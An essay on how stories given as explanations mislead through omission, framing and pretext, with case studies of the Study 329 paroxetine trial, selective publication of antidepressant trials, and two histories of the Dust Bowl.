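# When a story given as an explanation misleads, and what that does to it as a justification

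## What it means for a story to explain, justify or mislead

People and institutions often defend a belief or decision by telling how it came about. An employer recounts the events that led to a dismissal, or a research team recounts how a hypothesis led to an experiment. The teller usually wants to explain why something happened and to persuade the audience that it was right, or at least reasonable. An account that contains a falsehood can fail at both. So can an account in which every sentence is true, if the teller leaves out an important fact, arranges the events in a suggestive order or offers a reason that played no part in what happened. Philosophers, judges and psychologists have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly using different terms.

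Suppose a warehouse manager dismisses a packer named Ruth. He writes to her that she arrived late eleven times between January and March, that he warned her in February, that she kept arriving late, and that he has therefore ended her contract. Suppose all of this is true, but the personnel files also show that he dismissed six of the warehouse's 40 packers. Three came from the 20 who were often late, and three from the 20 who were almost always punctual. The six were the only packers who had filed claims for unpaid overtime.

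The manager's letter is a **narrative**, or story, which is an account that selects, orders and connects events so that an outcome makes sense. He offers it both as an **explanation**, an answer to why something happened or why someone believed or did something, and as a **justification**, a set of reasons meant to show that a belief or action is right or acceptable. Lateness is his **stated reason**, the consideration he gives when someone asks him to explain or justify what he did. His **operative reason** is the consideration that actually moved him, and the files suggest it was the overtime claims. An operative reason can be a good one, and people often state theirs openly, but Ruth's problem is that the manager's stated and operative reasons differ.

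The letter is **misleading** because it tends to give a reasonable audience a false belief on the question at issue, here that Ruth would still have her job if she had come in on time. A statement can mislead without being false or intended to deceive. More narrowly, the letter is a **half-truth**, a true statement that misleads because it omits something the audience needs to understand it. If the manager wrote about lateness to hide his real motive, lateness was a **pretext**. If he sincerely but groundlessly believes that lateness was his motive, the letter is a **confabulation**. The wording could be identical in both cases, so Ruth cannot tell the two apart by reading the letter more closely.

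What she would like is a **faithful explanation**, one that reports what actually produced the decision, as opposed to one that is merely plausible. In principle she could get it from **mechanistic detail**, a description of the parts and steps that produced the outcome, such as the processes in the manager's brain. Nobody has that. The files do allow a rough **counterfactual test**, a check of whether the outcome changes, when circumstances change, as the stated reason says it should. If lateness drove the dismissals, late packers should have lost their jobs more often than punctual ones, and they did not: the rate was 15% in both groups. (This does not quite settle the matter. The manager might have dismissed three people for lateness and three for something else. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that all six had claimed overtime.)

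### Good reasons and operative reasons

Ruth was late, and lateness is a reason to dismiss someone, but whether the manager dismissed her for that reason is a separate question. Philosophers distinguish between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason, or "good reason", is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is one that the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The expected reduction in child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government may have adopted it because a few of its members hold stock in a low-sugar drinks firm. The policy could then be sound even though the official account of why the government chose it was untrue.

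"Operative reason" is slightly broader than "motivating reason", because it also covers considerations that moved someone without their recognising it. For example, the manager might have found Ruth irritating ever since she filed her claim, without ever connecting the irritation to the claim.

Good reasons also vary in strength. A fact can favour an action to some extent (philosophers say *pro tanto*) while other facts outweigh it. Ruth's eleven late arrivals are a reason to dismiss her, but her ten years of excellent work might be a stronger reason to keep her. A letter that mentions only the lateness can therefore mislead about whether the dismissal was justified, as well as about the motive.

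An explanation can also be correct and justify nothing. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, but she has not. His belief explains the killing, but he has no good reason to kill her.

Philosophers disagree about how far justification depends on what the person knew. Suppose a host serves guests a cake without knowing that it contains poison. According to what the encyclopedia entry calls perspectivism, the host may be justified in offering it. An objectivist can answer that offering it was wrong, however reasonable it looked. The dispute bears on stories because many of them are about what someone knew at the time. A false account of what the host knew misstates part of the justification itself if perspectivism is right, but for an objectivist it bears more on whether to blame the host than on whether the act was right.

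### Having good reasons for a belief and believing because of them

The same gap exists for beliefs. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who have followed a murder trial closely and have good evidence that the defendant, Mr. Mansour, is guilty. Both believe he is guilty, Miss Knowit because of that evidence and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Both have *propositional justification*, which means that the reasons they have support the proposition that Mansour is guilty. Only Miss Knowit has *doxastic justification*, which means that her belief, as she holds it, is justified. On the usual view, the difference lies in what each belief is based on.

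Turri thinks that even this is not enough. He describes a juror, Miss Improper, who knows that Mansour had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. She infers his guilt from exactly these facts, but she accepts that they make guilt overwhelmingly likely because tea leaves told her so. Her belief rests on good evidence that she uses badly. Other philosophers dispute whether such examples defeat the usual view. Either way, Miss Improper could give a true list of the evidence she relied on, leave out the tea leaves, and come across as a model juror.

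Anyone with the trial evidence can judge whether Mansour is guilty without knowing what Miss Not was thinking, but that evidence alone may not show whether she is justified in believing it. Jones (2004), in *Pragmatic Believing and Its Explanation*, argues that for most beliefs, with exceptions such as beliefs about one's own mental states, we have to know why someone holds the belief before we can tell whether the person is justified in holding it. So a justification often depends on an explanation, and an error in the explanation carries over into the justification.

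Jones also shows that a true account of how a belief began can be the wrong answer to the question of why someone holds it. A man sees posters for a concert and comes to believe that it will take place. A friend then tells him that, according to the local paper, the posters are a hoax. He trusts both the friend and the paper, and accepts that he now has good evidence against the concert. If his belief weakens, the posters are a fair explanation of why he held it. If it does not weaken at all, something else is sustaining it, perhaps his longing to see the band, even though "I saw the posters" is still an accurate report of how the belief began.

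### Lies, half-truths and silence

The manager could also have kept the overtime claims out of view by lying and writing that Ruth was late thirty times, or by dismissing her without giving a reason. American securities law has had to distinguish these options with some care, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) is a recent and unusually clear attempt to do so.

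Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored liquids such as No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on the sulfur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by around 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits making an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitting a material fact needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading.

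The Court held unanimously that the rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth requires a statement that the missing fact would correct. The Court's standard example is a seller who tells a buyer that two new roads may run near a property but doesn't mention a third that might cut through it. The Court also gives the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake, which is a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents and a half-truth if he tells them that he "had dessert."

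The ruling concerns only what one rule punishes, and it doesn't give companies a general licence to keep quiet. A different statute, the Securities Act of 1933, imposes liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can still act against companies that break its disclosure rules. The justices also declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, since that question was not before them. That question is harder for anyone judging a story, because every story leaves out nearly everything. The manager was right, for example, to leave out the colour of Ruth's coat. As a working test, the definition of "misleading" given above suggests that an omission matters if supplying the missing fact would change what a reasonable audience concludes on the question at issue. By that test, leaving out the overtime claims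 clearly matters.

### How well true statements deceive

Half-truths might still be less effective than lies, because an alert listener can notice that the speaker has dodged the question. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) tested this in negotiations. They use *paltering* to mean actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. The term is narrower than "half-truth", because a palterer means to mislead.

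In the main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing, $44–52 million for luxury condominiums and more than $60 million for commercial development. Each student negotiated with a buyer who, unknown to the student, worked for the researchers and always intended commercial development. The students knew that the buyer's firm built housing. The researchers had each student ask whether the buyer would use the property commercially, and randomly assigned the student to receive one of three kinds of answer. Some buyers told the truth. Others lied and said they planned housing. The rest, the palterers, avoided stating a plan and talked about their past, beginning with the line "We have only ever developed residential property before". Each student then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Their cash bonus rose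 with the final price. Afterwards, the student opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real intention.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest acceptable price | Buyer's honesty, rated after the envelope (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

Paltering lowered the price that sellers would accept by about $7 million, almost as much as lying did, and the differences between paltering and lying were not statistically significant. Before they opened the envelope, sellers trusted the palterers as much as the truth-tellers (5.05 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale, again not a significant difference).

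The exact figures are weak evidence about what happens outside the laboratory, because the experiment used 80 students, one scripted scene and buyers who had rehearsed their lines. In a second experiment, 98 pairs bargained by online chat, with ordinary participants as both buyers and sellers. When the researchers told buyers to palter, 83% of sellers wrongly believed that the buyer planned housing, compared with 38% when the researchers told buyers to be honest. The 38% is high partly because only about half of the buyers told to be honest obeyed, while a fifth paltered. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but sellers rated it at 2.8 once they knew the facts. Someone who tells a misleading story made of true sentences may therefore feel fairly honest, which is one reason not to rely on the teller's own sense of having been straightforward.

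Other researchers have alleged data falsification in several papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors, and she denies it. On *Living #49*, the Many Co-Authors web page about who collected this paper's data, three of her co-authors report that she did not help collect data for either of these experiments. Richard Zeckhauser answers that he does not know whether she did.

### What to ask of a story

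In the experiment, the envelope established what the buyer had in mind, and in the warehouse the personnel files did much the same for the manager. Real stories seldom come with such evidence. Six cases come close: a drug trial in adolescents and the journal article that reported it, two histories of the Dust Bowl written from the same facts, a prosecutor's reasons for removing jurors, people's explanations of their own choices, a retracted paper that misreported how its study was planned, and language models' explanations of their answers. Their subjects have little in common, but they are useful because each offers either a fuller record or an experiment to compare with the story, so a charge of misleading does not have to rest on suspicion.

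Three questions apply to all of them.

- **What was missing or false?** For Ruth it was the overtime claims and the treatment of the other packers.
- **Who would have concluded what?** An outsider who read the letter would have blamed Ruth's timekeeping. A colleague who had filed a claim of his own would probably have drawn a different conclusion from the same words.
- **How did anyone find out?** Somebody had to open the files, and Ruth, who had only the letter, could not.

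This selection excludes stories that nobody has been able to check, so the six cases cannot show how common misleading stories are. They may well over-represent the kinds of deception and error that leave records.

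## A drug trial in adolescents and the article that reported it

Study 329 was a clinical trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (brand names Paxil and Seroxat) in adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for it. In 2001 a journal article reported that the drug worked and that adolescents generally tolerated it well. Other researchers have since compared the article with the trial's protocol, the company's internal report and some of the forms doctors filled in for individual patients. The article misleads mainly through the results its authors emphasized and the names they gave to side effects, though few of its sentences are plainly false.

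### What the researchers planned and what they found

Between April 1994 and March 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18. The trial randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to a placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and the capsules looked alike so that neither patients nor doctors would know which treatment a patient was taking.

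The researchers had written a protocol that fixed in advance what the trial would measure and how. In it they named two primary outcomes, the results by which a trial succeeds or fails. Both used the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the average fall in total score over eight weeks. The other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The researchers also wrote down that a difference of 4 points between drug and placebo would matter clinically. Their secondary outcomes included two other depression ratings and three questionnaires on daily functioning, self-perception and health.

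In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial according to its protocol and found that paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on either primary outcome. Average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, and 66.7% of patients responded to paroxetine, compared with 55.2% on placebo. They also found no significant difference on any of the protocol's secondary measures that they could test. Imipramine did no better than paroxetine.

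The results fell short of the standard the researchers had set for showing that paroxetine worked. The drug might still help depressed adolescents, since a trial of this size can't rule out a real difference of 11 percentage points in response, which would be a worthwhile benefit.

### The 2001 article and the sales campaign

Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001), in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, drew a very different conclusion from the same trial. The abstract ends, "Paroxetine is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents." Two of the article's 22 authors were GSK employees.

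US regulators never approved Paxil for adolescents, but doctors could prescribe it to them anyway. Much of what is public about how GSK used the article comes from *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025). George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide while taking Paxil, is a partisan source, though he often quotes from government and company documents. According to Justice Department allegations that he quotes, Paxil's marketing team sent the article to all 2,000 of its sales representatives in August 2001, with a memo calling Paxil "truly a REMARKABLE product". A representative in Milwaukee noted after a visit having gone over the article with a doctor and "emphasized significance vs. placebo".

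In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reports that the charges included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents and an allegation that the Study 329 article was misleading and that GSK had helped to prepare, publish and distribute it.

Murgatroyd also quotes a company document from 1998, three years before the article, which warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not shown efficacy. If the quotation is accurate, it is strong evidence that people at the company knew how the trial had gone and wanted the public to hear something else. It is weaker evidence about the academic authors. Keller reportedly emailed GSK in 2004, after learning of the document, to ask why "we" had considered the study positive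 in 2001 if the company had considered it negative in 1998.

Who wrote the article is also disputed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an essay on industry ghostwriting that gives the critics' version, attributes every draft to a writer at a medical communications company, who worked from a summary of the company's report with limited input from the named authors. The article thanks her for "editorial assistance". The authors have denied that it was ghostwritten. Authorship matters for working out who intended what, but the article would mislead its readers equally whoever drafted it.

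Other researchers repeated the conclusion. Healthy Skepticism, a group critical of misleading drug promotion, lists articles that cite the one on Keller's trial. One of them, a 2006 paper in the same journal, cites the trial as support for the efficacy of paroxetine. Another reports a remission rate of 63.3% on paroxetine, a figure the article does give, but for an outcome the protocol did not include. Murgatroyd cites a count by two of the article's critics, Jon Jureidini and Leemon McHenry, who found 153 articles that referred to the trial's efficacy results by 2008. They judged that 68 of these repeated false claims about the results.

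### The planned outcomes beside the reported ones

The article's own table contains most of what a reader needs to see the problem on efficacy. The one thing missing from it is which measures came from the protocol, and adding that gives the following picture. (A score of 1 or 2 on the Clinical Global Impression scale means "very much" or "much" improved. K-SADS-L is a psychiatric interview.)

| Depression measure at week 8 | In the protocol? | Paroxetine | Placebo | p-value in the article |
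|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton total score | Primary | 8.24 | 9.88 | 0.13 |
| Response (score halved, or 8 or below) | Primary | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.11 |
| K-SADS-L, nine depression items | Secondary | 16.59 | 19.27 | 0.07 |
| Mean Clinical Global Impression | Secondary | 2.37 | 2.73 | 0.09 |
| Hamilton score of 8 or below | No | 63.3% | 46.0% | 0.02 |
| Hamilton depressed mood item | No | 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.001 |
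| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | No | 2.37 | 2.90 | 0.05 |
| Clinical Global Impression of 1 or 2 | No | 65.6% | 48.3% | 0.02 |

None of the four planned measures reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but all four unplanned ones did. The abstract describes the two primary outcomes in its methods but never reports their results, and lists the four unplanned measures in its results instead. It does say that paroxetine showed no significant advantage on ratings by parents and patients.

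The unplanned results are some evidence, since they all point the same way as the planned ones. But the eight measures overlap heavily, so they aren't eight separate pieces of evidence. And the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely some are to reach statistical significance by chance. Le Noury and colleagues counted 28 variables in the company's internal report.

How the four extra measures were added is still unclear. The article's methods section describes the two primary outcomes from the protocol and then states that five other depression measures were "declared a priori". Most readers would take that to mean the researchers chose them before the trial began. The company's report dates them to an analysis plan from about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never got it. Murgatroyd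 alleges that two of the four successful measures were added only after the researchers knew who had taken which drug, which would make "a priori" false in either sense.

One claim in the results section is false by the article's own figures. The authors list four measures on which paroxetine beat placebo, starting with "response (i.e., primary outcome measure)". But the p-value for response, as their methods section defines it, is 0.11. The result that did reach significance was a Hamilton score of 8 or below, which is only half of the definition of response and isn't among the five extra measures listed in the methods section. Paroxetine therefore beat placebo on three of the seven depression measures that the authors said they had chosen in advance, and neither primary outcome was among those three.

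### Suicidal events under the heading "emotional lability"

The article's table of side effects lists "emotional lability" for six patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. The phrase suggests mood swings, but according to a parenthesis in the text on serious side effects, it covered suicidal thoughts and gestures in five patients on paroxetine. A reader who only skimmed the table would not learn this.

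The label came from the coding system that SmithKline Beecham used to turn doctors' notes into standard terms. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original words with the system regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm. They found more patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour than either earlier count had.

| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
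|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because it includes events from the period after week 8 when patients were coming off the drug. It also includes one "possible" case each for imipramine and placebo, and the researchers identify three cases that others might code differently. Still, the gap between paroxetine and placebo is large in every row, including the one from the article.

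Grouping also obscured the psychiatric problems. The authors put them under "nervous system" with headache and dizziness, which were common in every group. The article's table lists 115 entries under that heading for paroxetine and 65 for placebo, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. Without headache and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, or about 4 to 1. (The remaining entries include tremor and sleepiness, so not all of them are psychiatric.) The authors also left out any side effect that affected fewer than 5% of patients. A problem that doctors had recorded under several names could easily fall below 5% under each one.

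Finally, the article reports serious side effects in 11 patients on paroxetine and only 2 on placebo, but immediately adds that the treating doctors attributed just one of the 11, a headache, to paroxetine. This accurately reports what the doctors thought, but it is poor evidence, because a placebo group is meant to show what a drug causes without relying on anyone's opinion about individual cases. Some of those opinions were very odd. One doctor, who knew that a patient was on placebo, classed the patient's suicidal thoughts as "definitely related" to the study medication, on the grounds that the medication had had no effect.

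### How far the reanalysis can be trusted

The reanalysis has weaknesses too, though they affect its findings on harms much more than those on efficacy. GSK made all 275 patients' case report forms available, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Le Noury and colleagues spent about a thousand hours reviewing 93 of the forms, or 34%. They chose patients who had left the trial early and eight others they already knew had become suicidal. That is a sensible way to look for missing side effects, but it can't show how common such omissions were among the other patients. The forms they reviewed were also missing at least 1,000 pages.

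They disclosed that two of them, David Healy and Jon Jureidini, had worked as experts for people suing GSK over paroxetine, so the group was not neutral. They also ran no statistical tests on harms, because they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests in this trial.

Ten of the original authors replied in January 2016 in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They objected that recoding side effects after the fact involves judgment, and that the people doing it had known which drug each patient took. (Le Noury's team reports that it coded without that knowledge.) They also objected that the reanalysis had counted events from the weeks when patients were stopping the drug, while the article covered only the main eight weeks. But the article did include at least one event from that later period, the headache that was the only serious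 side effect a doctor had blamed on paroxetine.

Their best point is that the difference in suicidality in Study 329 alone was not statistically significant. In an analysis by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, young people on antidepressants of this type were about twice as likely as those on placebo to become suicidal (risk ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). For Study 329 on its own, the interval ran from 0.42 to 33.21, which includes 1, or no difference. This one trial therefore can't settle the question, but an interval that stretches to a 33-fold increase doesn't support "generally well tolerated" either. Significance also depends on which events one counts. Murgatroyd quotes an FDA reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, who in 2003 called the difference in Study 329 statistically significant.

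None of this supports the claim about efficacy. Le Noury's team needed only the company's report to assess this, and the team's figures matched the report exactly. Keller and colleagues agree that the drug failed on both primary outcomes, and they defend the article by saying this is "clear in the abstract and text of the publication". The abstract, however, leaves out both results. The table gives both p-values, and the discussion section mentions that the drug did not beat placebo on total Hamilton score, but the results section presents the other primary outcome as a success.

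They also explain why they added measures. By the time they analysed the data, specialists thought that the Hamilton scale worked poorly for young patients. This is a reasonable motive and may have been the real one, but it fits awkwardly with the fact that two of the four successful measures come from the Hamilton scale. The 2001 article could easily have reported that the planned outcomes failed, that the authors had lost confidence in the scale, and that other measures looked better. Readers could then have decided how much weight to give each part.

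In a 2013 letter, GSK said that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not misleading. But the article could have misled readers even if its authors believed what they wrote.

### Which sentences the conclusion needed

Most of the article is true. The patients, doses and p-values in the main table match those in the company's report, and the authors acknowledge some weaknesses, such as the large improvement on placebo. The clearest falsehood is the claim that the primary response measure succeeded. "Declared a priori" may be a second, depending on what happened in 1997. Murgatroyd alleges a third, the statement that every author had access to the data. The article's second author, Neal Ryan, testified that none of the psychiatrists had seen the raw data.

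If an editor had struck out all three false sentences, the abstract would not have changed, since none of them appears there. It would still have moved from four favourable results to "effective", and a busy doctor, or a sales representative in Milwaukee, would have come away with the same belief. The conclusion depended on leaving out one true sentence, that paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either primary outcome.

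The evidence for that sentence in the abstract supports, at most, something like "some secondary measures suggest a benefit". Several authors seem to have agreed when lawyers questioned them under oath. According to Murgatroyd, Ryan described the trial as showing a "signal" of efficacy, and another investigator, Michael Strober, called it "suggestive".

The discussion section contains a more ordinary half-truth, that treatment with paroxetine "results in clinically relevant improvement in depression scores". Patients on paroxetine did improve a great deal, but those on placebo improved nearly as much. The improvement attributable to the drug was well under half of what the protocol treated as clinically meaningful.

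The claim about safety depended more on wording. If the table had listed "suicidal thoughts or behaviour" instead of "emotional lability", it would have been much harder to describe the drug as "generally well tolerated". The treating doctors' opinions also supported the claim by giving readers a reason to discount the 11 serious cases that the article openly reported.

The problems a reader could have detected depended on which documents the reader had. Someone with only the article could have found the failed primary outcomes and the false claim about response by comparing its table with its text. A reader needed the protocol to learn that the four successes were unplanned, and the company's report to see that the article undercounted suicidal patients. Only the case report forms showed that the report had also missed some side effects. Doctors who received the article as a handout had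 none of these other documents. Outsiders obtained the company's documents largely through lawsuits, and a full independent reanalysis appeared 14 years after the article.

### The journal's review and later evidence

The journal took no formal action on the article until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while a review is under way. Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, three weeks earlier. He and Jureidini think the lawsuit prompted the notice, which is plausible given the timing, but the journal declined to comment on why it acted then. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ* and a longstanding critic of the trial, complained to Retraction Watch that the journal didn't state the concerns in the notice.

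A judge has since dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*), which left the decision about retraction with the journal. On 19 March 2026, Murgatroyd (2026), in *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation*, asked the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether to keep indexing the journal. He wrote that the review was entering its ninth month and that the article was still on sale without a retraction.

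Other trials gave the 2001 conclusion little support. *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents* (2006) reports the second trial in adolescents, which had 286 patients and found nearly the same response on drug and placebo (p = 0.702). According to Murgatroyd, that trial had finished in 1998, and a third had failed about six months before the Keller article appeared. If so, GSK knew of two further failures when it began to send out the article.

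People who combine trials statistically can still get the right efficacy figures from an article like this one if they ignore the abstract and copy the planned outcomes from the table. A review of such analyses, *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents*, reports a pooled effect for paroxetine of −0.16 standard deviations (negative means fewer symptoms), with a confidence interval from −0.86 to 0.54, which is a small and very uncertain benefit. Copying the published figures doesn't work for harms, because the counts of suicidal events are in doubt.

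Some analysts now study this kind of problem directly. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, published in August, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) restricted their analysis to outcome data that they could verify at source. They also set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems shift the overall estimates. One of their stated reasons is that reanalyses have exposed major reporting problems in influential trials, a description that fits Study 329.

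### The same selection in other antidepressant trials

Study 329 could be an unusually bad case that lawyers picked out because it was bad. To find out how common such reporting is, we need a set of trials assembled without regard to how the articles turned out. The FDA has such a set because companies that want approval for a drug must submit the plans and results of their trials, whether or not they publish them. FDA reviewers then judge each trial by the primary outcome in its plan.

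Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues used these files to check what journals had published. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), they looked for a published article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were reported as negative or questionable.

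So a doctor who read every published article would have found that 94% of the trials looked positive, when the true figure was 51%. Most of that gap came from trials that were never published, but the 11 misreported trials matter more for judging a single article. Of the 48 articles with a positive message, 11 reported trials that the FDA had not accepted as positive. A reader who picked one of the 48 at random had a nearly one in four chance of picking a story like Keller's.

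Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, in an update with the same main title. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and the inflation is the effect size in the journals minus the effect size in the FDA's files.

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2004) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
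| Share that the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Negative trials reported transparently | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size from the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size from journal articles | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(The 11% comes from the 2022 paper. The 3 in 36 of the original count would be 8%.)

Reporting seems to have improved quite a lot, but companies and authors still transparently reported all 15 of the newer positive trials and only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, a rough estimate given such small numbers). In relative terms, the journals overstated the effect by about a third for the older drugs and about a fifth for the newer ones. Both groups of drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's own figures, so selection exaggerated a real but modest benefit in adults. The comparisons do not show who was responsible, since companies may have held negative results back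 or journals may have turned them down.

The comparisons cover only efficacy, but there is separate evidence of the same pattern for harms. *Duty to Warn*, an article defending the FDA's suicide warning on antidepressants, describes a study in which Hughes and colleagues compared what companies had posted in online registries about 142 trials of psychiatric drugs with what appeared in journals. The journal articles omitted 62% of the deaths and 53% of the suicides recorded in the registries. The suicide percentage is based on very few cases (8 of 15).

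Checking a regulator's or company's file does not always catch this, because the file can already contain the misleading label. SmithKline Beecham's internal report used "emotional lability" before the Keller article did, so anyone comparing the two would have found the same term in both. *Duty to Warn* also describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who read company reports on four antidepressants, including paroxetine. In some cases, the summary listed "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" where the individual patient's narrative clearly described a suicide attempt.

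## Two histories of the Dust Bowl written from the same facts

Readers could in principle check the Keller article against the trial's protocol, but a decade of history has no protocol. A historian decides afterwards where the account starts, which events to include and what counts as the outcome, and two careful historians can decide differently.

In 1979 two American historians, Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster, published books about the southern Great Plains in the 1930s, when years of drought and enormous dust storms ruined farms in parts of Kansas, Oklahoma, Texas, Colorado and New Mexico. Bonnifield's was called *The Dust Bowl* and Worster's *Dust Bowl*. Cronon (1992) compared the two books in *A Place for Stories* and found that both drew on many of the same documents and agreed on most of the facts. Yet Bonnifield concluded that the people of the Plains had triumphed over a natural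 disaster, while Worster concluded that American farming had caused an ecological disaster.

### From a list of events to a plot

Cronon, an environmental historian, first tries to write the history of the Plains as a bare list of events. Horses arrived from across the Atlantic, and Native peoples used them to hunt bison. Human migrants arrived too, and people fought a lot. The bison herds disappeared and Native peoples moved to reservations. Settlers ploughed the grass and raised wheat and corn, and sometimes the crops failed for lack of rain. In the 1930s there was a particularly bad drought with many dust storms, and then the drought ended. Farmers began to pump water out of the ground, and they still raise crops and cattle.

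He thinks this list reads as if a child were trying to tell a story without quite knowing how. Nothing in it leads to anything else. But even this list is selective, since a complete one would give a colourful sunset in September 1623 as much space as the destruction of the bison, and nobody could write it or learn much from it.

Bonnifield and Worster each turned part of this list into a story. The table follows Cronon's reading of the two books.

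| | Bonnifield | Worster |
|---|---|---|
| Grassland before the farms | Difficult country with some of the world's best farming soil | An old and delicate ecosystem, always close to drought |
| Settlement and ploughing | Farmers learn to live on hard land | Farmers plough for profit and ignore the land's limits |
| Drought of the 1930s | The disaster itself | A normal part of a dry, cyclical climate |
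| Dust storms | Mainly natural | Mainly the result of how people farmed |
| Federal programmes | Planners who barely know the region try to push farmers off it | Planners prop up the economy that did the damage |
| Ending | Those who stayed rebuild, and the nation eats better | A wasteland, with further crises to come |
| Main agent | Ordinary residents | Capitalism |
| Lesson | Local people can solve their own problems if the government lets them | An economy that refuses natural limits will cause more disasters |

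Bonnifield and Worster agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Both criticize the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, though Bonnifield thinks its planners interfered too much and Worster thinks they changed too little. Most of the other rows also show differences of emphasis or judgment. The row on dust storms shows a factual disagreement about whether ploughing caused them, and at least one of the two answers must be wrong or exaggerated. It is therefore only roughly true that the two books were written from the same facts.

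### Where the story starts and stops

Both historians leave out most of the first half of Cronon's list. Worster opens with grassland that had taken millions of years to develop, but his plot begins with white settlement, and he gives the Native peoples of the region only a few pages. According to Cronon, Bonnifield essentially follows the plot of an earlier historian, James Malin, in which settlers arrive knowing nothing about treeless country and gradually adapt to it.

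Starting the story earlier changes who gains and who loses. The historian Richard White's account of the Pawnees begins with them living fairly comfortably on the eastern Plains, where they farmed and hunted bison. It follows them through European diseases, attacks by the Sioux and the loss of the herds, and ends in the 1870s, when they left for Indian Territory. The frontier stories start at about that point, and the "wilderness" they open with is what remained of the Pawnees' home.

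Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, ended his life story even more abruptly, saying of the buffalo's disappearance, "After this nothing happened." Cronon admires the line but warns readers about it. The Crow went on living on their reservation, and a reader who thinks the people ended where the story does is mistaken. So a sympathetic story told by a participant can also mislead, at least about what came next.

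The choice of plot also had practical uses. In 1936 a committee appointed by Roosevelt wrote in *The Future of the Great Plains* that settlers had mistaken wet years for normal ones, expanded their farms and refused to accept that drought would return. If so, the region needed the expert planning that the New Dealers were offering. McLeman, Dupre and colleagues (2013) report in *What we learned from the Dust Bowl*, a review of research on the period, that several scholars suspect supporters of the New Deal of playing up bad farming for political ends. Bonnifield's book had a political setting too, since he wrote when conservative criticism of the welfare state was gaining support. These motives are good reasons to check both accounts, but they don't show that either is false.

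### Whether historians find plots or make them

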